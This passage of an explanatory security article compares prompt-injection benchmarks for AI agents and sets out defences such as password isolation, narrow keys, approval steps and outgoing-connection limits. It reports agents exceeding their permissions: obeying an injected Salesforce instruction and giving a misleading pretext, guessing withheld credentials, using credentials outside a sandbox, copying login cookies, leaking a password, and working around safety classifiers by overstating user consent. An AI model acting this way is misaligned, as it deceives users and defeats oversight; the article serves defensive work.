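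Changing the attacks can also reverse which model resists them better. The older coding program had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, while the stronger program had success rates of 90.93% against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with a program that tried and combined known techniques, and PYMNTS gives the attack success rate as 1%. The later result of zero came from a different set of attacks, so the two browser results do not show a trend.

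VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed this year. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI covered only connectors, which link a model to outside accounts and data. Google had moved the subject from its model card to a separate safety framework, and Meta had published no card for its closed model.

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison because one outside company runs the same attacks on many models. Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, with a 9.2% failure rate within 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general safety classifiers on and their injection screens off, while it tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out any of its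 models that were targets in the competitions that produced the attacks, because such models tend to score worse.

### Outside tests

The benchmark supports Anthropic's claim that its newer models resist known injections well. It does not test auto mode or ordinary web browsing. Other outside tests have found failures, but they tested different products and cannot establish an overall failure rate.

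Reco, a security vendor, tested Claude Fable 5 as an agent handling customer records in Salesforce. A false "routing note" in one record contained an instruction to look up another company's deals. The agent's standing instructions were to treat such fields as data and report any commands in them, but it ran the query and told the user that the lookup was meant to avoid interfering with an existing deal. This explanation made the attacker's order look like a plausible part of the agent's task, so a user reading it might have approved the query. An attacker would still have needed a way to get the results out.

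Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the browser around the model. An attacker who can insert text into the agent's conversation can mislead the user. If the agent can also send text from the conversation to an outside server, the attacker can read the conversation. If the agent also has a tool that retrieves private records, the attacker can steal those too. The firm also found that many AI browsers use versions of Chromium, the software Google Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. An injection could then send the agent to a page that takes over the browser, and screening the model's actions might not detect the theft.

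Staged attacks by LayerX and Forever Security also succeeded against Anthropic products. Neither has published a test of the September browser configuration with auto mode, so the reported zero rests on Anthropic's own testing.

### Passwords the model never sees

Because screens miss some attacks, developers also need limits that work when the model has been deceived. Kirk and Daly point out that agents can't reveal secrets they never received, so the strongest limit for passwords is to keep them away from the model altogether.

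A separate program can hold the passwords and handle the login. When the agent tries to sign in, the program compares the site's address in the browser with the one saved with the password. If they match, the program fills in the form and tells the model only that it has done so. On a lookalike domain, the agent may mistake the page for the real site and try to sign in, but the addresses won't match, so the attacker won't get the password.

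This works only if the program uses the real address of the connection, because a browser can display a false address, as GitHub Copilot's did. The program must also remove the password from any screenshot or page code that goes back to the model.

Checking a page's address against saved logins requires the user to save each login beforehand, and it sometimes blocks a genuine page because the company has moved its login to another domain. It gives no protection once the agent is logged in. It also can't help when the agent creates a new account or enters a card number at an unfamiliar shop, because there is no saved address to check against.

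An agent that is refused credentials may also look for another way in. Anthropic gave its models desktop tasks that started at a login screen, without the credentials. Every production model tried to guess them in every run, and Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and Anthropic has removed them from future training. The filling program should stop the task or hand it to the user, because the model may not stop by itself.

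Passwords and keys elsewhere on the computer remain a risk. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with credentials and files placed outside it. Mythos 5 used them in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers can avoid the remaining risk by not storing valuable keys on the same machine as the agent.

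### Short-lived keys and logged-out browsing

Many programming tools need a key that the agent can use directly. Developers can limit the damage at the last stage of an attack, when the attacker uses a stolen key, by giving the key few permissions and a short lifetime. If the developer in the quillparse example had given the agent a key that could only download packages, the attacker could not have used it to publish a malicious version.

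Narrow keys take work to set up, and a task can fail halfway because the key lacks a permission. Short lifetimes give little protection against an automated thief, who can use a key within seconds. How much they help also depends on how the agent gets the next key. Many services issue short-lived access tokens along with a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, the agent posted a refresh token in a Telegram chat. An attacker who gets a refresh token can keep obtaining access until someone revokes it. Kirk and Daly recommend central, secure storage for secrets, but note that companies still find it hard to supply short-lived access to hundreds of agents.

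Logged-out browsing protects accounts by giving the agent a browser with no saved sessions. Even if a page persuades the agent to open the user's mail or change a setting, the agent has no account to act on. It also can't reach member prices, personal records or anything else behind a login. A logged-out agent can still download malware or repeat a scammer's phone number in its answer.

A separate browser profile on the user's own computer may not keep an agent out of the user's logged-in accounts. Kirk and Daly asked an agent to search X on a computer already logged in to the site. The agent opened a new Chrome profile that wasn't logged in, then accepted a suggestion to copy cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, from the other browser into its own. The attempt failed for technical reasons. Running the agent's browser on another machine, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT agent,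 keeps the user's local cookies out of reach, but a user who logs in there creates a new session that the agent could misuse.

### Approval before a payment or sign-in

An approval step stops an attack just before the harmful action. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Each approval request interrupts the user, and an agent working overnight may wait hours for a response.

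People can also approve requests out of habit. The attack on Cursor needed only one keypress from the developer. A permanent approval is riskier, because the user grants it before knowing what the agent will do with it. In another test by Kirk and Daly, the user had chosen "always allow" for some passwords in Apple's Keychain. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 later retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to an attacker over Telegram without further approval from the user.

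In auto mode, a classifier can judge routine actions so that the user has fewer questions to answer. But the user then loses the chance to catch the classifier's mistakes. A reasonable division is to let the classifier handle file edits and page visits, and to require a person's approval for any new payment recipient or login.

If the model writes the request for the user's approval, it may repeat the attacker's pretext, as Fable's explanation did in Reco's test. Ordinary software should instead fill in the amount, the recipient and the real address, and keep the record of what the user has approved. A model's statement that the user agreed is not enough to release a payment, because Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use where Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

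### Restricted outgoing connections

Restricting outgoing connections blocks an attack at its last stage, when the agent tries to send data out. If a coding agent can reach only its package registry and the company's own servers, a command that sends a key anywhere else fails, even if an attacker has tricked the agent into running it. Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so security teams can check for themselves how its restrictions work.

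When an agent can open only sites on an approved list, someone has to add each new site that a task needs, and a developer in a hurry may turn the restriction off. Search agents are harder to restrict than coding agents because they have to open pages from all over the web. If the developer runs public searches separately from work on private records, as OpenAI recommends, only the private work needs the restriction.

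An agent can still send stolen data to a permitted site. If a list of permitted domains includes GitHub, for example, an agent can publish a secret in a stranger's repository there. Preventing this requires rules for specific accounts or repositories, which take more effort to maintain than a list of domains and are easier to get wrong.
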